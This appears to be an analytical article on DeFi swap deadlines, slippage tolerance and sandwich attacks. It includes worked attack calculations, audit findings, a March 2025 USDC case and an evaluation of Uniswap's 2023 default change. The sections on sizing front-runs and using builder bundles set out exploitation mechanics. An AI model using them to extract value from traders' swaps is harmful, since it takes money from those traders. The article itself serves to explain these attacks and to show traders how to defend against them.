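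Reviewers have reported this mistake repeatedly. Vulners' *Missing transaction expiration check* (2023) describes it in the lending system Venus, which made it when selling tokens on PancakeSwap, another exchange. CodeHawks' *Deadline is set to block.timestamp in swap function* (2023) reports it in the lending project Beedle, and the judges accepted it as a medium-severity problem.

Even reviewers have misunderstood this mistake. CodeHawks' *Incorrect deadline for swapping* (2023) correctly explains that a contract of The Standard, a stablecoin project, could execute a swap with an outdated slippage limit. CodeHawks' *SmartVaultV3::swap() deadline parameter is too low* (2023), by another reviewer, mistakes `block.timestamp` for a very short deadline and warns that swaps might fail. It recommends either letting users set the deadline, which would work, or using `block.timestamp + 60`, which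 would do nothing. CodeHawks still lists this second finding as valid.

Uniswap's v3 guide passes `block.timestamp` as the deadline in its sample contract, which Uniswap describes as unfit for production. The newer v4 guide, also titled *Swap*, tells developers never to use `block.timestamp` as the deadline, but its code sets the deadline to `block.timestamp + 20` inside the contract, which has the same effect. The guide first shows a function that accepts a deadline from the user, but the complete version at the end omits that argument.

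Reviewers disagree about how serious this is. On CodeHawks (2024), a judge reviewed a finding that a late swap in the MorpheusAI project could "steal positive slippage" from the owner. The judge first accepted the finding, then rejected it on grounds of severity. CodeHawks' *Use of `block.timestamp` as Swap Deadline Offers No Price Protection* (2024) was classified as a known issue. Zellic's *Uniswap liquidity provision has unnecessary deadline* concerns a contract that set its deadline to two minutes after `block.timestamp` when depositing into a pool. Zellic rated the finding only informational, reasoning that the deadline check always passes and that deadlines are meant for transactions prepared off the blockchain.

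Zellic is right that no time passes between contract calls within a transaction. The delay comes earlier, between signing and inclusion in a block, so the danger depends on what the person signed. If they signed a minimum output based on a quote, a useless deadline lets the effective tolerance grow without limit. If the contract calculates the minimum as it runs, or uses zero, an attacker doesn't need to wait, and a proper deadline would prevent little. It therefore makes little sense to give every contract with this line of code the same severity rating.

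OWASP's *SCWE-141*, an entry in a public catalogue of contract weaknesses, shows a simple repair in which the swap function accepts a deadline from the user, checks it and forwards it to the router. The user, or the interface acting for them, has to choose the deadline before signing. A deadline stored in the contract is no substitute, as another CodeHawks finding (2025) shows for a contract with one deadline for all its swaps. Once that deadline had passed, every swap would revert until the owner set a new one, and if the owner avoided this by choosing a date far in the future, users would be left without protection.

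Software outside the blockchain can cause the same problem through its defaults. Trading Strategy's *uniswap_v2.swap* documents the function `swap_with_slippage_protection` in eth_defi, a Python library for automated trading. The function's default deadline is 9223372036854775808, or 2⁶³ seconds after the start of 1970, which is about 292 billion years away. The documentation calls this "forever". Both of its examples set a slippage tolerance but no deadline, so a developer who copies them will send swaps that never expire.

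The default tolerance, by contrast, is very strict. The function takes `max_slippage` in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so the default of 0.1 means 0.001%, not 10%. On a quote of 2,000 Y, the minimum output is 1,999.98 Y. A swap with these defaults would revert after almost any unfavourable price movement, but if it stayed pending until the fair output had doubled, an attacker could still take half of that output.

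### How long the deadline should be

A short deadline makes some otherwise acceptable swaps fail, and the trader then needs a new quote and a new signature. RareSkills recommends setting the deadline minutes after signing, long enough for the swap to get through a congested period but no longer.

Based on the waiting times Adams and colleagues measured in 2023, a four-minute deadline would have stopped around one swap in 200, and a 12-second deadline about one in ten. Both shares would be higher on heavily congested days.

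The benefit depends on how far the price is likely to move. If movements are random, the typical change grows with the square root of time. For a token with an annual volatility of 60%, an assumption chosen only for illustration, one standard deviation works out as follows:

| Deadline | Ethereum slots before it | Typical price movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 0.08% |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 0.19% |
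| 30 minutes | 150 | 0.45% |
| 3 days | 21,600 | 5.4% |

With Uniswap's default deadline of 30 minutes, a favourable price movement of typical size would roughly double a tolerance of 0.5%. This seems acceptable for an ordinary swap, particularly since few swaps wait that long. A five-minute deadline would reduce the exposure and, judging by the 2023 data, cause few extra failures. Over three days, a typical movement is ten times as large as the tolerance, so the percentage the trader chose no longer means much. More volatile tokens need shorter deadlines, because the movements in the table grow in proportion to volatility.

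In *Allow deadline to be omitted*, a proposal for Uniswap's interface, NoahZinsmeister estimated that leaving out the deadline would save between 1,000 and 5,000 units of gas per swap, and mentioned a related effort to reduce unwanted failures. At 12 gwei per unit, the largest saving would be 0.00006 ETH. That is too little to justify omitting the deadline from a swap that might wait to execute, though omitting it makes more sense where something else ensures that the swap executes promptly or not at all.

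Some traders need more time. If several people have to sign for a shared account, five minutes may pass before the last of them has seen the request. A deadline of a day or more would give them enough time, but the last person would be approving a minimum based on a quote from the day before. They would do better to agree on the trade first and get a fresh quote once everyone is ready to sign.

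## How a sandwich attack uses up the tolerance

Anyone who reads a pending swap's minimum output can calculate how far the pool's price can move before the swap fails. In a sandwich attack, a searcher moves the price just that far before the swap executes, so the victim receives almost exactly the minimum.

### The three trades

Heimbach and Wattenhofer work through an attack on the swap of 10 X in the pool of 100 X and 100 Y. The quote is 9.066 Y, so a 1% tolerance sets the minimum output at 8.975 Y.

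| Trade | Paid in | Taken out | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker buys Y | 0.529 X | 0.524 Y | 100.529 X and 99.476 Y |
| The victim's swap executes | 10 X | 8.975 Y | 110.529 X and 90.500 Y |
| The attacker sells the Y | 0.524 Y | 0.635 X | 109.894 X and 91.025 Y |

The attacker ends with no Y and 0.106 X more than at the start, before network fees. The victim gets 0.091 Y less than the quote. Searchers call the first trade the front-run and the last one the back-run.

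The front-run raises the price of Y by about 1%. The victim's swap then raises it by another 21% because the order is large and the pool is small. The attacker buys at an average of 1.008 X per Y and sells at 1.211, so most of the gain on each token comes from the victim's price impact. The tolerance determines how many tokens the attacker can buy before the victim's swap.

Ordinary trades use up the same tolerance. If someone had sold 0.3 X just before the attack, the victim's output would already have fallen to 9.014 Y, and the attacker could have taken only the remaining 0.039 Y.

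The attacker wants the three trades to be adjacent, because any trade in between can make their calculation wrong. After the front-run, the victim's swap is right at its limit. If anyone else sells even a little X before it executes, the swap reverts, and the attacker has to sell the Y back at about the price they paid. They then lose about 0.003 X to the pool's fees on their two trades, plus the network fees.

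A trade between the victim's swap and the back-run is just as dangerous for the attacker. The victim's swap has pushed the price of Y well above the outside market, so other traders want to sell Y to the pool. If one of them sold about 9 Y before the attacker did, the pool would return to roughly one for one, and the attacker would again lose about 0.003 X instead of gaining 0.106 X.

Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, describe a sandwich attack on 10 May 2025 whose three trades took positions 10, 11 and 12 in one Ethereum block. The attacker spent 1.587 ETH on a token called RATO. The victim then spent 0.83 ETH and received 157.4 million RATO, about 5.8% less than the 167.1 million they would have received if the attacker had not bought first. The attacker then sold the RATO from the first trade for 1.642 ETH.

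### How large the attack should be

In Heimbach and Wattenhofer's model, the attacker has unlimited funds, can put transactions in any order, and pays only the base fee for the two attacking trades. This is the worst case for the trader, but it is realistic when the attacker works with whoever builds the block.

If a is the amount of X spent on the front-run, the attacker wants to maximize

profit = X received from the back-run − a − network fees for two transactions

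The best front-run size a is the smaller of two amounts. The first is the size that would earn the most if the victim had set no limit, which is finite because the attacker pays the pool's fee on both trades and the fees eventually grow faster than the gain. The second is the size that leaves the victim with exactly the minimum output. With any larger front-run, the victim's swap would revert and the attacker would have nothing to profit from.

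The second amount is easiest to find without pool fees. After the front-run, the victim receives xyd / ((x + a)(x + a + d)), compared with a quote of yd / (x + d). Setting the first equal to (1 − s) times the second gives

(x + a)(x + a + d) = x(x + d) / (1 − s)

In the example, (100 + a)(110 + a) must equal 11,000 / 0.99, so a is 0.528 X. The pool's 0.3% fee changes this only slightly, to 0.529 X. The following table applies the full model, with pool fees, to other tolerances:

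| Victim's tolerance | Attacker's front-run | Victim receives | Attacker's gain before network fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.263 X | 9.021 Y | 0.053 X |
| 1% | 0.529 X | 8.975 Y | 0.106 X |
| 5% | 2.73 X | 8.613 Y | 0.528 X |
| 50% | 43.5 X | 4.533 Y | 5.04 X |
| No limit | about 3,390 X | 0.008 Y | 9.41 X |

In every row but the last, the tolerance sets the size of the attack. Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer (2023), in *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on Decentralized Exchanges*, found the same across a range of trade sizes when they compared the largest attack the tolerance allows with the attack that would earn the most without a limit. The second was so much larger that, at realistic tolerances, attackers would always leave the victim with only the minimum output.

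The last row also shows that even a loose limit gives substantial protection, because without one an attacker with enough money could take 94% of what the victim put in.

### Where the profit comes from

Without pool fees or network fees, the attacker's profit is

P = d·s(d + x) / (d·s + x)

In the example, this is 10 × 0.01 × 110 / 100.1, or 0.110 X. The full calculation gives 0.106 X because it includes pool fees.

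The formula follows from what is left in the pool. The attacker buys some Y and sells all of it back, so the only Y that leaves the pool for good is the victim's. Without fees, the quote would be 9.091 Y and the minimum 9 Y. If the victim receives the minimum, 91 Y remain in the pool. The product of the reserves must still be 10,000, so the pool must hold 109.89 X. It started with 100 X and the victim added 10, so the attacker has taken the missing 0.11 X.

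When the trade is small compared with the pool, P is close to d × s, where d is the amount sold and s is the tolerance. An attacker can therefore make about $100 before costs from a $10,000 swap with a 1% tolerance.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer also prove that the attacker's profit can't exceed the victim's loss. In effect, the attacker sells the pool the 0.091 Y that the victim didn't receive. The pool's price is highest just after the victim's swap, at about 1.222 X per Y, and the attacker can't sell for more than that. At this price, the victim's loss is worth 0.111 X, slightly more than the attacker's profit of 0.110 X.

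The result depends on using that price. If Y still costs 1 X on other exchanges, the victim could replace the missing tokens for 0.091 X, which is 0.019 X less than the attacker gained. The difference comes from arbitrageurs, who trade between markets when prices differ. They would have earned a little more by bringing the pool's price back to the outside price if the attacker hadn't already moved it part of the way.

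Attackers' measured profits have also been smaller than their victims' losses. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) examined 2,932 sandwich attacks on privately sent Ethereum swaps in November and December 2024 and found that victims lost $409,237 while attackers made $293,786, or 72% of what the victims lost.

### Why attackers ignore small trades

The attacker pays the pool's fee twice, so a sandwich in a 0.3% pool makes a loss unless the victim's swap raises the price by more than about 0.6%. This sets a minimum size for a victim worth attacking. Heimbach and colleagues calculate it as

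f·x / (1 − f)²

which is about 0.30 X in the example pool. Anyone selling less than this is safe from a profitable sandwich, even with no minimum output at all and even if the attacker pays no network fees. The threshold grows with the pool, so in one holding 10,000 X it is about 30 X.

This explains why sandwich attacks are more common in small pools. Suppose the victim sells the same 10 X with the same 1% tolerance, but in a pool of 10,000 X and 10,000 Y. Without fees, the attack would still earn about 0.1 X. But the attacker has to spend about 50 X to move the price far enough, and the fees on buying and selling come to 0.3 X. Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo (2025), in *A Sea of Coins*, studied tokens newly launched on Uniswap v2, whose pools are mostly very small. They found that sandwich attacks were widespread there and attributed this to the higher profits in pools with little liquidity.

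The fees that discourage attackers go to the pool's liquidity providers, who therefore earn a little from every sandwich. They may lose this gain if traders who know about the attacks trade less or go elsewhere.

Network fees raise the threshold further because they don't depend on the size of the trade. If the two attacking transactions cost $5 in total, a $300 swap with a 1% tolerance isn't worth attacking, since the attacker can take about $3 at most. This fits what Adams and colleagues found, that swaps below $1,000 in the large ETH–USDC pool lost almost nothing to slippage.

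### When the worst accepted price becomes the price received

An attacker who can see the slippage limit and arrange the trades has no reason to leave the trader a better price than the limit requires, so the trader tends to get the worst price they would accept. Traders usually think of the tolerance as an allowance for bad luck, which is reasonable if the price moves at random rather than being moved by an attacker.

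Competition between attackers doesn't help the victim either. Searchers who find the swap all calculate the same best attack and compete to carry it out. The winner may have to give up nearly all the profit to get the right place in the block, but the victim still receives 8.975 Y.

The attacker needs to know about the swap in advance, control the order of execution, and earn enough to cover the costs. Each of these conditions can fail.

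In the public mempool, a searcher can read both the swap and its minimum. Without the minimum, the searcher has to guess how large to make the front-run, and may make the victim's swap revert by going too large or miss some of the profit by going too small. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that for this reason MEVBlocker, a service that shows users' swaps to searchers in the hope of getting the users a rebate, removes the slippage tolerance from what searchers see.

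Hiding a swap doesn't help if the attacker can predict it. On Base, only the operator that orders pending transactions is supposed to see them, but Heimbach and colleagues found that bots attacked traders whose behaviour was so regular that the bots didn't need to see their transactions.

Early sandwich bots could influence the order of transactions only through fees. Miners mostly sorted transactions by the fee offered, so a bot would bid slightly more than the victim for the front-run and slightly less for the back-run. Rival bots did the same, which drove up the bids, and the trades could still end up in the wrong order. For example, somebody else could trade after a bot had paid for its front-run but before it could sell.

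Bundles removed this risk. A bundle is an ordered list of transactions that a searcher sends directly to a block builder, to include together or not at all. Flashbots, which develops software for searchers and builders, introduced the service in 2021, when miners still built the blocks. The attacker copies the victim's signed transaction from the mempool and puts it between the front-run and the back-run. Because the transaction is signed, the attacker cannot change the victim's instruction, but can still choose what comes before and after it. If the victim's swap would revert, the builder leaves out the whole bundle, so the attacker neither holds unwanted tokens nor pays a network fee. Heimbach and Wattenhofer call the attack "virtually risk-free" under these conditions.

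Transaction data reflect builders' control over the order. Mizrach and Yoshida found that, on 1 October 2024, when a transaction reached the mempool had no significant effect on its position in the block. But being the front-run of a sandwich increased a transaction's chance of landing in the first quarter of the block by about 48 percentage points.

Sandwich attacks are less reliable when the attacker can't place trades directly before and after the victim's. Heimbach and colleagues studied swaps that were meant to have some protection from front-running, on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. Only 0.25% of the sandwiches they found around private Ethereum swaps had all three trades next to each other. In the rest, other transactions came in between, or the attack stretched over several blocks. The attacker made a gain before fees in 91.9% of cases, compared with 98.9% for attacks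 in the public mempool. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers counted only bots that made a gain in at least 60% of their attacks.

Fair ordering rules don't always prevent attacks either. Tron, another blockchain, has a public mempool but processes transactions in the order they arrive. Bots there seem to attack by getting a front-run to the block producer before the victim's swap arrives. But adjacent trades were again very rare.

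The third condition, a profit after costs, is harder to meet on some other networks. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied rollups (networks built on top of Ethereum) with private mempools. Most of the apparent sandwiches there were false positives, and the median net return was negative.

### How builders take most of the proceeds

On Ethereum, an attacker may keep little of the profit from a sandwich. Many searchers can see the same swap in the public mempool, and each needs a builder to include their bundle, so they compete by offering the builder larger payments, usually through the fee on the back-run. A searcher who expects to gain $100 will pay $95 rather than lose the opportunity to another searcher.

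EigenPhi, a firm that tracks such trades, put the attacker's revenue in the RATO attack at $128.34 and the costs at $124.03, which left a profit of $4.32. The fee on the back-run alone was 0.0527 ETH, nearly all of the revenue.

The figures for October 2024 are similar. Mizrach and Yoshida found that back-runs paid an average fee of 0.0248 ETH, or about $63, ten times as much as the other two trades in a sandwich. EigenPhi estimated the bots' net profit that month at only $2.70 per attack. Builders pass part of these fees to validators through their bids.

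Such profit estimates can be badly wrong for rarely traded tokens. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' forum, examined 30 days of EigenPhi's data from around March 2026. EigenPhi's dashboard showed $4.75 million in profits for sandwich bots and $1.40 million in fees and tips, which would mean that the bots kept most of the proceeds. But three attacks accounted for $4.70 million of the profit, and all three figures were errors. In one case, the dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million on a $1.44 swap. It had left out the 90% fee that the token's contract charged on every trade, so it credited the bot with tokens the bot didn't have. After correcting for the three attacks, the post estimates that bots earned less than $1 per attack. On the same figures, they paid about $22 per attack in fees and tips.

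Attackers keep more of their profit when fewer of them know about the swap. Heimbach and colleagues counted attacks on private Ethereum swaps and found that only seven bots carried them out, paying 59% of their gross profit in fees.

### The USDC swap of March 2025

On 12 March 2025, a trader used a Uniswap v3 pool to swap about $220,800 of USDC for USDT. Both tokens are worth almost exactly one dollar, so the trader should have received about 220,800 USDT, but they received about 5,300.

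*Charting the Q1 market chaos* (2025), from Kaiko, a firm that sells market data, reconstructs the attack. Just before the swap, the attacker sold nearly 20 million USDC into the pool, which pushed the price of USDC down to 0.024 USDT. The victim's swap executed at that price, and the victim lost about $215,500. The attacker then bought the USDC back in the same block and paid the builder about $200,000.

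Some press reports reverse the direction of the first trade. Ledger Insights' *Are Ethereum block producers using DeFi for money laundering?* and the Spanish-language outlet CriptoNoticias both describe the attacker as draining the USDC from the pool, which would have made USDC scarcer and given the victim a better price.

The attacker made about $8,000, according to FXStreet's *DeFi user loses over $700K USDC in a sandwich attack* (2025). The builder therefore received about 25 times as much as the attacker kept. The case also supports the model's assumption of unlimited funds, since the attacker obtained $20 million to attack a swap about a hundredth of that size. Ledger Insights notes that the front-run also involved another exchange (Curve) and a lending system (Aave).

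The swap had no effective minimum output. Ledger Insights reports that the trader failed to set one. A Uniswap employee quoted by FXStreet said the trade bypassed Uniswap's own interface and went through the old v3 router, and that the slippage "looks like" it was set to 100%. Any minimum in the transaction can't have been higher than the 5,300 USDT the trader received, so the tolerance was at least 97.6%, on a pair of tokens whose prices seldom differ by more than a fraction of a percent.

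The trade was one of six similar swaps that day, which together turned 732,583 USDC into 18,636 USDT, according to ForkLog's *Sandwich-attack victim swapped $732,583 for $18,636* (2025). A person might forget the slippage limit once, but doing so six times suggests a faulty program or a deliberate choice. Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, thought a faulty bot or a poor interface might be to blame.

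Others suspected money laundering. The pseudonymous founder of DefiLlama, a site that tracks decentralized finance, suggested that a criminal could create an easily exploited swap and send it privately to a bot they controlled, so that the dirty money would come back as trading profit. He noted that the funds had passed through a service resembling a mixer, which hides where money comes from, and then through a series of single-use addresses.

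Michael Nadeau, the analyst who first publicized the trade, also considered laundering possible, but doubted that a launderer would pay a builder $200,000 when a mixer would be cheaper. This is a strong objection unless the builder was involved. Ledger Insights found that the same builder received about $440,000 from five other large transactions that day, after mostly small payments over the previous month. These may well have been the other five swaps. But an honest builder would also have received large payments from searchers competing to attack those swaps, so the payments don't show whether the builder was involved. Evidence that the swaps had appeared in the public mempool would make laundering less likely, because any other searcher could have taken the money.

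It is therefore uncertain whether anyone lost $215,500 against their will. Ledger Insights suggests a minimum of about 219,000 USDT would have been appropriate. With that limit, the attacker could have taken at most about $1,800, and the actual front-run would have made the swap revert.

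## Choosing the tolerance: failed swaps against exploited swaps

Traders lose money when ordinary price movements exceed a tight tolerance and make their swaps fail, but a loose tolerance loses them money to attackers. Exchanges face the same dilemma when they set a default tolerance, as Liyi Zhou and colleagues described in *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020). If the default is too low, only a few trades can succeed in each block, and if it is too high, attackers profit. Two years later, Heimbach and Wattenhofer presented a way to calculate the tolerance, with one threshold for attacks and another for failures.

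### The tolerance at which attacks start to pay

A sandwich attack takes two transactions, so it makes a loss unless it earns more than two network fees. Let b be the network fee for one swap, d the dollar value of the victim's swap, and s the tolerance. The victim can lose at most s × d, and the attacker can't gain more than the victim loses. An attack is therefore unprofitable if

s × d < 2b, or s < 2b/d

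The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, along with two later ones, but its simulations use the right direction.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer assumed a $4 fee per transaction, so the attacker's two transactions cost $8. At that cost, a $1,000 swap is safe with any tolerance below 0.8%, a $10,000 swap below 0.08%, and a $100,000 swap below 0.008%. The limit falls as the swap grows because the attacker's costs stay the same.

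It also tightens as fees fall. Liu (2024), in *Essays in FinTech and Behavioral Economics*, puts the average network fee for a swap on Ethereum in December 2021 at $93.30. The table compares that fee with $4 and with an illustrative 40 cents, the cost of a swap using 160,000 units of gas at 1 gwei per unit with ETH at $2,500.

| Network fee for one swap | Safe tolerance for $1,000 | Safe tolerance for $10,000 | Safe tolerance for $100,000 |
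|---|---|---|---|
| $93.30 | 18.7% | 1.87% | 0.187% |
| $4 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| $0.40 | 0.08% | 0.008% | 0.0008% |

With fees at their December 2021 average, a trader could have allowed 1% on a $10,000 swap without attracting an attacker. When fees are 40 cents, even 0.01%, the smallest nonzero tolerance that Uniswap's service for developers accepts, is enough to attract one.

The rule is slightly too loose for swaps that are large relative to the pool, because the attacker can gain more than the victim's loss is worth at the starting price. If two transactions cost 0.1 X, the 10 X swap from the earlier example would count as safe under the rule at a 1% tolerance, but an attack would still earn 0.006 X. The error is negligible when the swap barely moves the price.

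### What a failed swap costs

A trader could avoid attacks by setting the tolerance close to zero, but the swap would then fail whenever the price moved slightly the wrong way. Heimbach and Wattenhofer estimate the cost of such failures, as a fraction of the swap's value, as

p/(1 − p) × (0.375b/d + m)

where p is the probability that the swap fails at a given tolerance and m is the average price movement against the trader in the cases where it fails.

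The first factor is the expected number of failures before the swap succeeds, which is about 0.053 if p is 5%. The term 0.375b covers the network fees of trying again. It is the sum of 0.25b, because a failed Uniswap swap uses about a quarter as much gas as a successful one, and 0.125b, because the base fee can rise by up to 12.5% before the next block.

Suppose each attempt at a $10,000 swap has a 5% chance of failing, and each failure costs $1.50 in network fees and leaves the trader with a price that is 0.2% worse on average, or $20. A trader who retries until the swap succeeds will have an average of 0.053 failures (0.05 / 0.95), so the expected cost of failures is about $1.13 per swap.

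The expected cost of failure falls as the tolerance rises, because fewer swaps fail. The second threshold is the tolerance that equals this expected cost. Below it, a trader can expect to lose more to failures than an attacker could take. Both p and m depend on the tolerance, so software has to find the threshold by trying different values.

The algorithm then compares the two thresholds:

- If the failure threshold is below 2b/d, it sets the tolerance just under 2b/d. Attacks don't pay there, and a tighter tolerance would only cause more failures.
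- If the failure threshold is at or above 2b/d, no tolerance avoids both problems cheaply. The algorithm sets the tolerance at the failure threshold and accepts that somebody may attack.

The software estimates p from the pool's recent block-to-block price changes. If the price moved against the trader by more than 0.27% in 1% of those blocks, a swap with a 0.27% tolerance should fail about 1% of the time. Heimbach and Wattenhofer used the last 2,000 blocks, or about seven hours. Their estimates for the 1% level were off by around 10% or less, compared with more than 50% in several pools when they used only 200 blocks.

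Lower network fees have little effect on the failure threshold. In the $10,000 example, fees made up only $1.50 of the $21.50 that each failure cost. But the attack threshold falls in proportion to the fee, so the range between the two thresholds narrows. In a pool with a failure threshold of 0.02%, a safe tolerance exists for swaps up to about $40,000 when the network fee is $4, but only up to about $4,000 when the fee is 40 cents.

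A trader whose swap is above that size can split it into smaller ones, which Heimbach and Wattenhofer also recommend because it reduces the price impact. Each part has to be worth less than 2b/s, so the trader needs about d × s/2b parts and pays about d × s/2 in network fees, regardless of the fee b. Splitting a $100,000 swap so that every part is safe at 0.08% costs about $40, whether the trader makes 10 swaps at $4 or 100 at 40 cents. This is half of the $80 an attacker could have taken from a single swap at the same tolerance, but few people would want to sign 100 transactions to save $40.

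### The algorithm on data from January 2021

Heimbach and Wattenhofer tested the algorithm on 120,000 blocks from January 2021, before Uniswap v3 existed. In each block and each of eight pools, they simulated swaps of five sizes, from $10 to $100,000, at an assumed network fee of $4. They ran every swap once with their algorithm and once with a tolerance of 0.5%, Uniswap's default for all swaps at the time. These are the results for the busiest pool, USDC–WETH:

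| Swap | Tolerance | Swaps that failed | Swaps counted as attacked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | algorithm | 36 | 0 | $0.004 |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 253 | 0 | $0.02 |
| $10,000 | algorithm | 6,814 | 0 | $1.44 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 253 | 119,747 | $51 |
| $100,000 | algorithm | 14,697 | 101,371 | $32 |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 253 | 119,747 | $501 |

The algorithm reduces attacks by accepting more failures. Nearly 6% of the $10,000 swaps failed at least once, compared with 0.2% under the default, but the failures cost far less than the attacks they replaced. For $1,000 swaps, the default was about right. For $10 swaps, 2b/d was 80%, so the default was much too strict, and a few hundred swaps failed for no benefit.

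The average price change between blocks for a $1,000 swap was about 0.02% in the USDC–WETH pool and less than 0.01% in the USDC–USDT pool. Pools with little trading often needed a lower tolerance than busy ones, because many blocks contained no trades and the price didn't change. The algorithm left more than 80% of $100,000 swaps open to attack in the USDC–WETH pool, but under 3% in the quieter LINK–WETH pool (LINK is the token of Chainlink, which supplies price data to contracts).

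In the LINK–WETH pool, the fixed default cost about 270 times as much as the algorithm for the largest swaps. This ratio probably overstates the algorithm's benefit. The simulation counted every swap above 2b/d as attacked and charged it the whole tolerance, without allowing for the pool fees the attacker pays on both trades. Heimbach and colleagues later calculated a minimum profitable size, which implies that nobody can profitably attack a $10,000 swap in a 0.3% pool holding more than about $3.3 million of the token sold. The USDC–WETH pool almost certainly held more. Many of the 119,747 simulated attacks on $10,000 swaps would therefore have lost money, so real searchers wouldn't have made them.

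The simulation also understates the burden of a failed swap on a person, because it assumes that the trader tries again in the next block, about 13 seconds later. A person has to notice the failure, read a new quote and sign again, which takes longer and gives the price more time to move. Some traders may reasonably accept a small loss to an attacker to avoid starting again.

The case against a fixed default doesn't depend on these assumptions. When Heimbach and Wattenhofer repeated the test with a network fee of $2, the limit for a $1,000 swap dropped from 0.8% to 0.4%, just below Uniswap's default. At the same prices, the simulated cost of using the default for that swap rose from 2 cents to about $5.50 in the USDC–WETH pool. The size of the increase depends on the assumption that every attackable swap gets attacked, but a tolerance that is safe at one fee can become unsafe at another.

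### Uniswap's change of default in March 2023

On 16 March 2023, Uniswap began replacing its fixed default tolerance of 0.5% with one calculated for each swap. The new default was the estimated network fee divided by the value of the swap, but never less than 0.1% or more than 5%. After a few days of testing, the change became permanent around 20 March.

In the notation above, the new default is b/d, half of the attack threshold. Where the formula applies without the limits, the attacker can take at most b and must pay 2b. This margin is useful because an attacker can place several victims between one front-run and one back-run and pay the two network fees only once. With two equal victims, the safe tolerance for each drops to about b/d. Chemaya, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Power of Default* that about 6% of the sandwich attacks on Uniswap and Sushiswap, a similar exchange, had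 more than one victim.

The 0.1% floor removes this protection from larger swaps:

| Network fee | Swap | Default tolerance | Most an attacker can take | Attacker's network fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1,000 | 0.4% | $4 | $8 |
| $4 | $10,000 | 0.1% | $10 | $8 |
| $4 | $100,000 | 0.1% | $100 | $8 |
| $0.40 | $1,000 | 0.1% | $1 | $0.80 |
| $0.40 | $10,000 | 0.1% | $10 | $0.80 |

The floor exposes swaps above $8,000 when the network fee is $4, and swaps above $800 when it is 40 cents. A 0.1% tolerance is still far better for a large swap than 0.5%, because it cuts the maximum loss to a fifth.

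Chemaya and colleagues measured the effect of Uniswap's default change using all Uniswap and Sushiswap trades on Ethereum in March 2023, about 5 million swaps. Sushiswap served as a control because it had started as a copy of Uniswap and kept its default at 0.5% all month.

The researchers had to infer each trader's tolerance from the minimum output in the signed transaction. They ran an Ethereum node connected to up to 500 others and recorded when each transaction first appeared in the mempool. For each swap, they looked up the pool's reserves at that moment, calculated the quote the trader had probably seen, and compared it with the signed minimum. To keep this manageable, they used only swaps that went through an official router and a single pool. They could infer the tolerance for 1,187,141 swaps on Uniswap and 19,111 on Sushiswap.

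The method gave a negative tolerance for 2.6% of the Uniswap swaps, meaning the trader had apparently demanded more than the pool could pay when the swap appeared. Only 6.9% of these swaps succeeded, so many of the minimums were too high. Faulty software may have set some of them, and in other cases the estimate of when the trader got the quote may have been wrong.

Before the change, 24% of the Uniswap swaps and 67% of the Sushiswap swaps had a tolerance of 0.5%. Another 14% on Uniswap had exactly 5% or 10%, round numbers that people probably typed in themselves. Afterwards, only 4.7% of Uniswap swaps had 0.5%, and the share at 0.1% rose from about 2% to 11%. Most traders with a 0.5% tolerance seem to have accepted the interface's default, though some may have chosen it deliberately.

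To measure losses, the researchers looked for pairs of opposite trades in the same pool and block with someone else's swap between them. The two trades had to come from the same wallet or have matching amounts. The researchers left out rarely traded tokens, whose dollar prices are unreliable, and pools that didn't trade every day. In the remaining 824 pools, they found 36,158 attacks that cost traders $16.6 million in March. The median loss was about $70 and the average was $459.

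The following losses include both attacks and the network fees of swaps that failed because of the tolerance:

| Exchange | Traders | Loss per $100 before | Loss per $100 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | all | $0.0371 | $0.0168 | −54.7% |
| Uniswap | default tolerance | $0.1366 | $0.0137 | −90.0% |
| Sushiswap | all | $0.0816 | $0.0706 | −13.5% |
| Sushiswap | default tolerance | $0.1369 | $0.1302 | −4.9% |

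The paper's text gives a 4.9% fall in losses for all Sushiswap traders, but its table gives 13.5%. The table is right, since a drop from 0.0816 to 0.0706 is 13.5%. The 4.9% figure is for the default users and probably ended up in the wrong sentence. Liu repeats the error in her dissertation.

### How much of the fall came from the new default

Traders weren't assigned to the two exchanges at random, and the first half of March 2023 was an unusual time to measure losses. From 10 to 13 March, USDC traded below one dollar after a bank holding part of its reserves failed. People rushed to swap large sums while prices were moving quickly, which gives attackers good opportunities. Losses would probably have fallen once the market calmed even if Uniswap had changed nothing, a possibility Chemaya and colleagues don't discuss.

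Dividing the reported daily losses by the reported loss rates suggests that trading in the Uniswap pools they studied fell from about $2.4 billion a day before the change to about $1 billion after it, a drop of nearly 60%. On Sushiswap, it fell by about 40%, from $26 million to $15 million. The turmoil therefore seems to have hit Uniswap harder, and Sushiswap, with little more than 1% of the trading, may not show what would have happened on Uniswap without the change.

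Taking Sushiswap's decline into account reduces the estimated effect. If Uniswap's losses per $100 would have fallen by the same percentage as Sushiswap's, 13.5%, without the new default, then the default cut them by a further 48%. If they would have fallen by the same amount, 1.1 cents per $100, the remaining reduction is 36%. Both reductions are large but smaller than the 54.7% in the paper's abstract.

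The comparison of default users is more convincing. Before the change, these users lost almost the same share of their trades on both exchanges. Both groups then went through the same USDC turmoil, but losses dropped by 90% on Uniswap and hardly at all on Sushiswap. The mechanism is also obvious, because a trader whose tolerance falls from 0.5% to 0.1% can't lose as much to an attacker.

But this result rests on only 20,477 Uniswap swaps, less than 2% of those whose tolerance the researchers inferred. They also had to identify default users differently before and after the default changed. They first counted anyone with a tolerance between 0.45% and 0.55%, and later anyone whose tolerance was within 20% of their estimate of the new default. Traders who found the new tolerance too tight and raised it dropped out of the group, which would make the improvement look larger than it was for the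 original users.

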